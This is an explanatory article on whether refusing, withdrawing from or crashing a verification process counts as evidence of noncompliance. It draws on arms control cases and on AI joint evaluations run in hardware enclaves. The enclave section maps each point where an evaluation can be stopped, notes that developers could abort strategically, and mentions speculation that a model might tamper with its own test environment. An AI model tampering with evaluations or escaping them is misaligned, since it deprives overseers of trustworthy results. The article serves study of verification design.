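# Refusal, withdrawal or crash during verification as evidence of noncompliance

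## What does it mean to treat a refusal, a withdrawal or a crash as evidence?

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Inspectors visit a chemical plant, or an evaluator questions an AI model, and everyone else relies on what they report. Sometimes there is no result to report because the party being checked refuses to let the inspectors in, withdraws partway through, or its machine crashes. The others must then decide what the missing result means. Courts and treaty negotiators have dealt with this problem for decades. It now arises in AI too, because developers and outside evaluators have begun to run tests inside protected hardware that neither can see into.

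In the first of two invented cases, a state has signed a treaty that lets inspectors visit suspected weapons sites at short notice. When inspectors arrive at a military compound, the guards keep the gate shut. The government says that the compound has nothing to do with the treaty and that its contents are secret. In the second case, an AI developer has agreed with a rival to test its newest model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The model and the test questions are on a locked-down machine in a data centre. The machine crashes forty minutes into the test, before it has sent out a score, and the developer reports a hardware fault.

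Everyone can see that stopping an inspection at the gate is a deliberate choice, and the argument is about the reason for it. If verification crashes in a data centre, the rival does not even know whether anyone stopped it on purpose.

A *refusal* is a decision to decline an inspection or test before it starts. A *withdrawal* is a decision to leave an inspection, an evaluation or a whole agreement after joining it. An *abort* is any end of a test run before its result is released, whatever the cause. A *crash* is an abort that nobody chose, and a *strategic abort* is one that somebody chose in order to keep an unfavourable result from coming out. Some aborts are neither, such as when an evaluator deliberately has the machine shut down for a good reason, having noticed its secret questions leaking. The *tested party* is the state or developer whose site or model the others want to check.

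"Abort" describes what an outsider can observe. "Crash" and "strategic abort" describe causes, which the outsider has to work out.

### Four effects a rule can give to a missing result

A treaty, law or contract can make the missing result itself a breach by creating an *access duty*, an obligation to let inspectors in. A state that refuses them entry breaks this duty, whatever the site contains. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI capable of destroying humanity, adopts the same mechanism for AI.

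A *rebuttable presumption* goes further, because the court takes the hidden fact as true until the tested party disproves it. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products including software, the court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was bound to disclose. The defendant may rebut this. The claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, and must still prove the damage. Courts must also limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily judges will use the presumption.

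A *deemed violation* cannot be rebutted. A contract for an AI evaluation might provide that a run without a score counts as a failed test. The developer would then fail even if it proved that lightning had struck the data centre. The draft AI treaty uses this kind of wording for different conduct. It says that unauthorised AI development over the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

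Finally, a missing result can trigger further steps without a finding of guilt. Under the draft treaty, a state with a concern notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the concerned state can take it to the treaty's executive council and ask for a challenge inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes possible responses to ambiguous findings in general. A verifier could sample more heavily around the suspicious area, move to more intrusive checks or, in extreme cases, demand that the tested party switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. Such a shutdown could be very expensive for a party that nobody has found guilty of anything.

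The choice between these effects matters most when a machine crashes. If the hardware did fail, the developer has broken no promise. Under a presumption, it would still have to prove the fault, and under a deeming rule it would count as noncompliant even if it did. If the rule only triggered further steps, the developer might need to do no more than a second run.

### Why breaking the access duty does not prove the hidden violation

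If a treaty requires a state to admit inspectors and the state refuses, it has breached the treaty, whatever the site contains. Concluding that the state is hiding weapons requires a further premise about why states refuse, which is easy to overlook and may be false.

Two states under the same treaty might each refuse to let inspectors into a compound. One keeps nerve gas there. The other has a codebreaking unit, which the treaty allows but which the state would never show to foreigners. Both refusals breach the treaty, but an observer who knows only that each state refused can't tell which one is hiding weapons. It would help to know how often violators refuse and how often otherwise compliant states do, which is a question of probability rather than treaty interpretation.

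A developer that never promised to finish an evaluation breaks no duty by walking out, but its departure may still be quite informative, for instance if it left just after its own staff had run similar questions in-house. When refusing an inspection is itself a breach, treaty members can penalize the refusal without proof of the suspected violation, because inspections are worth little if anyone may skip them without consequence.

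### Adverse inference and the Corfu Channel case

A court draws an *adverse inference* when it concludes something against a party because that party failed to provide evidence it controls. *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice, is the classic international discussion of what control over the evidence should mean. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in a strait in Albanian waters, and sailors died. The British Navy had earlier swept the strait and found it clear. Three weeks after the explosions, it swept the strait again and found a freshly laid field of German-type moored mines.

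Britain had little direct evidence of who had laid the mines. It barely argued that Albania had laid them itself. It argued harder that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and produced a former naval officer who said he had seen the ships loading. The judges found this evidence insufficient for so serious a charge. That left the narrower claim that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

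Albania had exclusive control of the coast and the waters, and therefore of most of the evidence. The Court held that this control by itself "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". But because control also prevents the victim from getting direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The required degree of certainty stayed the same, since the inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

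The judges then drew the inference from Albania's conduct and from physical evidence. Albania had watched the strait closely enough to fire towards British cruisers that May, yet after the minefield was discovered it protested about the British sweep and not about the mines, and it opened no investigation. Laying the field would have taken between two and two and a half hours, and the minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. Court-appointed experts sent a blacked-out motor vessel past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers at the post heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The Court held, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible because it had known of the mines and had not warned the ships.

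Judge Zoričić was not persuaded, because the experts had assumed normal lookouts and normal weather, and the weather couldn't be known without the date of the minelaying, which nobody had. He also thought that a new government with no diplomatic experience might behave oddly for many reasons. This is a serious objection to any inference from silence, though it applies less to the physical evidence, on which much of the case depended.

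The same judgment contains a real refusal, by Britain. The Court asked for naval orders that might have shown whether the ships were there to spy on Albania's coastal defences. Britain declined to produce them, pleading naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The judges drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. They based their decision on other evidence of how the ships had behaved, including that the crews did not open fire even after the explosions.

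Jurists still disagree about how far a court should go when a state withholds documents. In a dissent from the International Court of Justice (2007) judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim against Serbia, Vice-President Awn Shawkat al-Khasawneh argued that the Court should have demanded unedited copies of Serbian defence council records and, failing that, inferred more freely. Bosnia's representative Sakib Softic told the news organisation IWPR (*Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*) that the Court had turned down his team's request for the records, saying it already had enough evidence.

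Under the Corfu reasoning, other states faced with the shut gate could rely on satellite pictures, purchase records and the government's own odd behaviour, along with the refusal itself. The refusal alone would fall well short of what a court needs to establish legal responsibility. But a rival deciding whether to keep trusting an agreement may reasonably act on much weaker evidence, and most disputes in AI evaluation are likely to be about trust of this kind.

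### How a joint evaluation runs, and where it can stop

A *joint evaluation* is a test of an AI model under terms that the developer and a rival or outside evaluator have agreed on. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the evaluator does not want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train its next model on them.

One way around this is to use an *enclave*, a hardware-protected area of a computer. The computer's operator cannot read the enclave's contents, because the chip encrypts everything it holds in memory. Both sides put their secrets into the enclave, which outputs only the score.

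That is safe only if both sides know which program is running in the enclave, which they learn through *attestation*. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the list of fingerprints. Each side sends in its own random number to ensure the signed report is fresh, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. The scheme depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding.

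Trask and colleagues' procedure puts attestation before either side loads anything of value. The table below follows their order but omits an optional exchange of dummy files.

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The developer gathers its model and code; the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code | Either side, by declining (a refusal) |
| Launch | One side, the host, starts the enclave and pays for it | The host, by switching it off, from here to the end |
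| Attestation | Each side requests the signed report and checks it | Either side, by sending nothing in |
| Loading | Each side uploads its files and code | Either side, by holding files back |
| Approval | Each side reviews the other's code, which may have parts blacked out | Either side, by withholding approval |
| Run | The enclave puts the questions to the model and computes the result | The host |
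| Release | The enclave sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand | The host, until the result is out |

Some of these exits can be automatic. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes a set-up that withholds the model owner's decryption keys if attestation fails, so the model stays encrypted.

Google DeepMind tried the procedure in 2026 on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with two evaluators, the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up. A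 more cautious evaluator could have withheld approval because of that code, and outsiders could not have inferred anything from the withdrawal about how safe the model was.

Most of the points at which a party can pull out come before the test runs. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 71 seconds. But the trial used an old public model and five rows of test data. A serious evaluation of a frontier model would run for far longer, leaving more time for something to break or for someone to change their mind.

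Once the run is under way, only the host can switch off the enclave, so the choice of host matters more than it first appears. But the developer's code runs inside the enclave, and a flaw in that code, planted or not, could also end the run. Trask and colleagues speculate that a model might tamper with its own test environment, which would stop the fingerprints from matching and halt the machine. Neither side would have chosen that abort, but it would be alarming evidence about the model.

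A developer can have a motive for stopping the test without seeing the score, because it can run similar questions on its own copy of the model beforehand and get a fair idea of the result.

The hardware does not prevent any of this. Trask and colleagues list privacy and veracity as the guarantees an enclave provides, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists a similar pair, confidentiality and integrity. Neither list includes a guarantee that the program will finish. An abort also destroys evidence, because the chip makes a new memory key each time an enclave starts and erases it when the enclave stops. Unless the program has already sent out or saved a partial score in a form somebody can still read, nobody can find out afterwards how the model was doing.

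## Which arms control treaties forbid refusing an inspection, and which allow it?

A treaty cannot physically force a state to admit inspectors, just as an enclave cannot force a test to finish. It can only set how serious a violation it is to refuse, and treaties differ on this. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe lets a state refuse inspectors access to some places without violating the treaty. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, a state must admit the inspectors but makes the final decision on which parts of the area they see.

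The idea of a challenge came from the test ban talks of the 1960s. The United States wanted compulsory visits to the sites of suspicious tremors, which might be earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviet Union saw them as spying. In 1966 Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation, proposed a compromise that became known as verification by challenge. Other states would challenge the suspected state to explain the tremor. It could answer with data or by inviting inspectors, but it would have no duty to admit anyone. If it kept refusing, the other states could treat that as grounds for leaving the treaty.

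Sweden's scheme relied entirely on what others would conclude from a refusal. It assumed that an innocent state would want to clear its name, but such a state might well refuse an inspection if the tremor happened next to a secret missile base. By 1993, when states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, "challenge" had come to mean an inspection that the challenged state must accept.

### A chemical weapons challenge inspection, step by step

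The rules are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A member that suspects another of noncompliance can first ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or go straight to a challenge inspection of any place under the other state's control.

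The requesting state sends its request simultaneously to the 41-member Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff carry out the inspection. The request must include the type and size of the site, the rule the other state may have broken, and the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow. The Director-General must pass the request and the location to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team lands.

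The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The two states concerned take no part. International law professor Masahiko Asada points out in his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection. It goes ahead if 11 members do either.

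Once the team has landed, the two sides settle the perimeter, the line around the area the inspectors may enter. The inspected state can accept the line in the request or propose a wider one around it.

| Deadline, counted from the team's arrival in the country | What the inspected state must do |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | Start recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | Accept the requested perimeter or propose another |
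| 36 hours | Bring the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours | Let the team inside the requested perimeter |

The two sides have a final 72 hours at the site to agree on a perimeter. If they still disagree, the wider perimeter becomes final. This delays the inspectors, but they have a right to enter the area in the original request either way. The process is faster at sites the state has declared to the OPCW.

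Including the 12 hours' notice, a state has up to five days to prepare. At first the state itself records which vehicles leave the site, and as Asada says, that record is meaningless if the state is removing evidence. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the record and may check departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. They may also take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Asada cites the arms control expert Michael Krepon, who argued that traces of chemical agents stay in the vessels that produced them despite extensive cleaning. If he is right, the five days matter less than whether the inspectors get to see the vessels.

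Under *managed access*, the host may limit what inspectors see. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals relevant to the Convention. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a room. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

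Managed access makes an outright refusal harder to excuse. A state with a codebreaking unit in the building could switch off the screens, lock away the papers and let an inspector walk through to confirm that there are no chemical reactors inside. It might still refuse even limited access, perhaps because the unit's existence is itself secret, but it would then have more to explain than if it had only asked to cover its computers.

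The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The Director-General receives the final version within 30 days.

### What follows if the host refuses

A state that refuses a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention breaches paragraph 10 of Article IX, under which each member "shall permit" the inspection. Article IX does not require the Executive Council to presume that the site held chemical weapons. The closest provision is paragraph 11, which obliges the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, so making no effort would be a second breach.

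The Article deals with poor cooperation by recording it. Under paragraph 21, the final report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, and every member receives a copy. The requesting state may propose an observer, and the report must mention if the host rejects the observer.

Lawyers disagree about who then decides whether the state has broken the Convention. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, write that the Executive Council ultimately determines it. But paragraph 22 only requires the Council to "address any concerns" about non-compliance and about whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. Asada traces this wording to the United States, which strongly opposed giving the Council or the conference of members the power to determine a violation. The text fits his account better. The difference may be small in practice,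 because a Council that thinks further action is necessary must take "appropriate measures" and can make recommendations to the conference. It can also consider charging a state that abused its right for some of the cost.

### The American exception

In 1998 the US Congress passed a law to put the Convention into effect. Section 6727 of *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the United States Code allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the country after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception. Under managed access, a host may take measures to protect national security, but it still has to provide access.

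Asada argues that the law does not breach the Convention, because members promised to admit inspectors but made no promise about what laws they would pass. The United States would be in breach once a President used the law to refuse an inspection.

The same law makes it unlawful for private owners to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection. But if an owner withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant by showing a judge probable cause and providing appropriate evidence or reasons from the requesting state. A judge who found the evidence too weak could keep inspectors out of a factory that the government was willing to open. Part X allows for this because it requires a host to provide the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property and searches.

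In the United States, the President could therefore refuse an inspection to protect a secret, or a judge could refuse one to protect a factory owner. The judge's refusal would probably not be a breach. Congress also wrote the President's power to refuse into law long before anyone had asked to inspect a particular site, so the existence of that power is not evidence of a hidden violation at any site.

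### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

During the final negotiations in 1992, some people expected three or four challenge inspections a year. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that none had been requested in the Convention's first 28 years, and there is no sign of a request since. When five European states had a concern about Russia in March 2026, they took the milder step of asking for clarification through the Council, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Russia replied eight days later.

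At a conference of the members in 2003, the United States accused Iran of stockpiling blister, blood and choking agents, but did not ask for an inspection. Asada offers several explanations. Inspectors might have found nothing, especially if nobody knew exactly where to look, and the public would have taken that as proof of innocence. The United States might then have found it harder to act on its own against a state it still believed was cheating.

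The accused state might also retaliate with a challenge. If it targeted a sensitive American site, the President would have to choose between admitting the inspectors and breaching the Convention. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could reveal an intelligence source. Governments may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the accused state.

Members have also disagreed about how routine challenge inspections should be. Britain wanted them reasonably often, arguing that inspections that never happen deter nobody. India replied that entering another's house should not be a casual routine. Many developing countries saw a challenge inspection as a last resort, to be used only after clarification had failed, although the Convention does not require states to seek clarification first. The absence of any request so far probably discourages states from making one,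 because the first request will be a very grave accusation.

In 1989 Britain proposed a second kind of inspection that would involve no accusation, but developing countries thought it too much like a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. South Africa suggested something similar in 2000. Asada suggested that a state might ask to inspect a friendly country over a technical question, just to overcome the initial reluctance to request inspections.

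The OPCW's more practical explanation is that members have asked for other kinds of mission. Its staff have worked on chemical weapons cases in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere under ad hoc arrangements. Some hosts invited them, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

OPCW members are unevenly prepared for a challenge inspection. By May 2025, 51 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. Such gaps could let a state delay an inspection team without refusing it. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions.

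No state has therefore ever broken the Convention's ban on refusing a challenge inspection. Nobody knows whether the Council would punish a refusal, or how much weight it would give one as evidence of noncompliance.

### Treaties that leave room to say no

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and similar weapons on the continent. Russia left it in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it. Under *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas* of its inspection protocol, inspectors could ask to inspect an area they chose. The host had two hours to answer, and paragraph 4 explicitly allowed it to refuse.

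A host that refused had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons of the kinds limited by the treaty. The section does not define how much assurance was enough. If the area contained such weapons belonging to certain internal security forces, the host had to let the inspectors see them. The refusal did not count toward the inspectors' quota of visits, and they could name another place at once.

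The same protocol gave no right of refusal when a state was destroying surplus weapons or certifying that it had converted aircraft to permitted uses. This was probably because the state chose the place and announced it at least 15 days ahead, so it had time to keep its secrets elsewhere. When inspectors picked an area at a few hours' notice, the state might not have had time to remove secrets from it.

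Refusing an inspection under Section VIII had few consequences for a host, whether or not it was complying, so a refusal alone revealed little. The host's assurance could be more useful if it included photographs or a partial visit, because the other parties could check these but not a bare denial.

An event outside a state's control can also prevent it from providing the access it promised. Treaties deal with such events as *force majeure*, the nearest thing in arms control to a crash. Under the conventional forces treaty, force majeure could excuse a host from showing the security forces' weapons immediately, but the host still had to show them "as soon as practicable".

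The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments on military openness among European and other states, has a similar exception. A state that receives a proper inspection request is supposed to accept it unless force majeure prevents the visit, in which case the state must explain why. The weakness of this exception is that the state claiming an obstacle usually knows most about it.

Inspections under these European commitments became routine, but chemical weapons challenge inspections never did. According to Asada, the 1986 Stockholm Document, which preceded these commitments, required a state to doubt another's compliance and give its reasons before requesting an inspection. By 1994 states had dropped both requirements, and they carried out 21 inspections that year. Governments find it easier to request and accept inspections that don't imply an accusation, and a refusal stands out more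 when inspections are routine.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule for cases where a member has a military base in a country that never joined, and that country keeps the inspectors out. According to Asada, the member would probably not be in breach if it could show that it had taken all necessary measures to get them in. The member, which knows what happened, therefore has to explain it, but is not assumed to be lying.

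### The test ban treaty's vote before the inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because some of the 44 states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. Its rules on refusal would require the host state to grant access but still leave it a good deal of control.

*Article IV*, an American commentary on the treaty's verification rules, recounts a long dispute over how an inspection should start. Some negotiators wanted it to go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, while others wanted to require a vote in favour. They settled on requiring at least 30 votes in favour within 96 hours. The Council has 51 members, so 22 of them can block an inspection by withholding their votes, and a state with that much support may never need to refuse one.

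The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself while the Council deliberates. According to the commentary, a prompt and thorough answer might make the inspection unnecessary, but if the state delays, the Council may approve the inspection before the state answers.

If the Council approves, the state must permit the inspection and help the team. It may protect its secrets, but may not use that right to conceal a nuclear test. According to a second American commentary, *Part II On-Site Inspections*, the host makes the final decision on access but must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. It can also declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. The inspection area may cover 1,000 square kilometres, and the full allowance would restrict 5 per cent of an area that size.

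Inspectors may work up to the edge of a restricted site and look at the open ground inside. If they can credibly show that they need to go further, some of them may enter for specific tasks. The American commentary nonetheless accepts that a host may in exceptional cases need to deny access to certain areas. So a host could lawfully keep inspectors out of part of the inspection area, but not out of the country.

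As with chemical weapons, the inspectors report on the cooperation they received, and the Council then addresses any concerns about non-compliance. The inspectors do not rule on guilt, and *Article IV* describes judging compliance as each state's prerogative. The treaty is more specific about penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. The Council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

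### What the United States concluded when Russia refused

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, offers a real case of refusal, which the chemical weapons rules do not. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, counting each bomber as one. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The treaty relied on declarations and up to 18 inspections a year to establish that number. In some of those inspections, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads.

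Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. As the United States prepared to resume them, Russia announced on 8 August 2022 that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. It cited a clause for exceptional cases and said that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept its inspectors from reaching American sites. The United States answered that Russian inspectors could still travel. That November, Russia also postponed a meeting of the joint commission that handled disputes under the treaty.

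In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with its obligations to allow inspections and to convene the commission. It called Russia's use of the exemption clause invalid.

The department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit throughout 2022, because inspections had stopped and Russia was very close to the limit, having declared 1,549 warheads that September. It called this a serious concern but made clear that it was not a finding of noncompliance with the limit. It assessed that Russia had probably been under 1,550 at the end of the year.

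This caution was sound, because Russia had another plausible motive for refusing. It was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming, so it had reasons to keep American officers away from its bases whatever its warhead count. But Russia's declared total was one warhead below the limit, so adding two would have broken the treaty, and the inspections it refused were the best way to detect such an increase.

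The United States could respond without settling the warhead question. In June 2023 it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sending some of the notifications the treaty required, calling these steps countermeasures to Russia's breaches. By then Russia had suspended its participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without inspections resuming, so American inspectors could never check the State Department's estimate.

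## What does the IAEA do when a state keeps its inspectors out?

The United States said it could not determine whether Russia had kept to its warhead limit, but was careful not to say that Russia had broken it. Nuclear safeguards have a legal rule for this situation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn their uranium and plutonium into bombs. If a country keeps inspectors out, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council because the Agency is "not able to verify" that no material was diverted to weapons, even if the Board has not found that any was.

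### Paragraphs 18 and 19

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, following the model text INFCIRC/153. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, take samples and install seals and cameras. They check for *diversion*, which means taking material that should be under safeguards and using it for nuclear weapons.

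Paragraph 18 of the model agreement lets the Board decide that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nothing was diverted, and call on the state to take it at once. The state must do so even if it has started the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, so it cannot use arbitration to delay inspectors.

Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it may report the state under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Agency's founding charter. It can do so without accusing the state of diversion. Before reporting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections so far have given and let the state offer any reassurance it can.

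Article XII.C has its own trigger, non-compliance. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and "shall report" it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off technical aid, ask for the return of equipment and material, and suspend the state's privileges as a member. None of these measures can force a state to let inspectors in, and only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

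Both routes can lead to a report to the UN Security Council, which the Board *may* make under paragraph 19 but *shall* make under Article XII.C. Once the Board finds non-compliance, it therefore has no discretion over whether to report, at least on paper.

### North Korea's samples did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material, including a little plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon. Separating plutonium from used fuel, or reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste, and the inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

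The mix of isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of the same element) depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should match, but the North Korean samples did not. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared them to two odd gloves in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA 1993). There should be undeclared plutonium to match the waste, and more waste to match the plutonium. The samples suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

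Blix said that errors in a first declaration are common and that questions usually clear them up. Some of North Korea's minor errors were resolved this way, but the major ones remained after six months of meetings.

A few kilograms of plutonium are easy to hide because they take up no more room than a fist, but by Blix's figures, producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the Agency looked for the waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two officials into a building near the reprocessing plant and told them it had one storey. They saw military equipment and nothing nuclear. The United States had supplied satellite pictures, taken during the building's construction, that showed a lower floor, now hidden by landscaping. Pictures of a nearby site showed what looked like a waste store being covered with earth. The road to it was gone and there were new trees.

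The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, it requested a *special inspection* on 9 February 1993. Ordinary inspections are limited to the places and records that inspectors can already see under the state's agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA can request a special inspection, which goes beyond those limits, when the state's explanations don't give the IAEA enough to do its job. It had never before demanded one at an undeclared site, and it did not demand one later even over Syria's suspected reactor.

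The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) shows that, under Article 77 of North Korea's agreement, the Agency could enter extra locations only "in agreement with" North Korea. Disagreements about the need for access would normally go to the dispute procedure. The Board avoided this on 25 February by declaring that access was essential and urgent, which triggered Article 18, North Korea's version of paragraph 18. It asked Blix to report back within a month.

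### Why North Korea said its refusal was lawful

North Korea denied that its refusal was non-compliance. It said the two sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, so the Agency had no grounds to inspect them. It also objected to the Agency's use of intelligence from a third party and accused IAEA officials of joining a plot to strangle the country. On 10 March it postponed receiving an inspection team because the United States and South Korea were holding a large military exercise and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war".

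Blix argued that if a state could exempt a building by putting soldiers and a few trucks there, any state could easily hide anything. He also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples. Like managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, that offer made it harder to find an innocent explanation for the refusal. The Agency's record also made it harder, because the officials had visited one other site that September, decided that it was not nuclear, and did not pursue it further.

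North Korea's complaint about third-party intelligence deserves more sympathy. It was still technically at war with the United States, which had taken the pictures, and any state in its position would wonder what else the visit was for. But the IAEA's suspicion predated the pictures and began with samples that North Korea itself had handed over.

On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement would stay in force until the withdrawal took effect three months later. Four days later, North Korea said that it "cannot receive" inspectors, which also blocked the ordinary inspections of its first declaration.

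The Board met again on 1 April and adopted a resolution by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and, under Article 19, that the Agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion. The resolution, printed in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993), has these findings in separate paragraphs joined by the words "Further finds". The Board then reported both to the Security Council.

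The first finding was that North Korea had denied access to information and to the two sites, and had then denied the ordinary inspections too. The second concerned what nobody could know as a result. Neither accused North Korea of diverting plutonium, and Blix said the Agency had not asserted that it had. He did tell the Security Council that the Agency's evidence pointed to plutonium North Korea had not declared. That strong suspicion rested on chemistry, and the refusal mainly prevented anyone from resolving it.

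In May, the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. It let inspectors back for limited work but never let them into the two sites.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the roughly 8,000 fuel rods in its reactor without letting inspectors pick out and set aside the ones that would have shown how long the fuel had been inside. This may have done more damage than the original refusal, since the rods were the best remaining record of how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Board cut off most technical aid on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear plants in return for two new power reactors. The deal put off the disputed inspection until much of the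 building work was complete, but the reactors were never finished and the inspection never took place.

### Is failing to verify the same as non-compliance?

The Board's two findings of 1993 leave room for dispute over whether a state has already broken its agreement if the Agency cannot verify that the state has diverted nothing.

Western governments come close to saying that denying inspectors access is itself noncompliance. They point to the state's general duty to cooperate (Article 3 of North Korea's agreement) and its specific duties to report and give access. If a state fulfilled these duties, the Agency would normally be able to verify. In a 2026 resolution on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA's Board noted the Director General's view that the prolonged lack of access was a matter of both proliferation concern and compliance.

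Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi (2026), argued instead in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that a finding under Article XII.C needs credible and verifiable evidence of a breach. He said that the Agency had never reported the diversion of even a gram of material in Iran, and that the Board was therefore telling Iran to remedy a violation the Agency could not establish.

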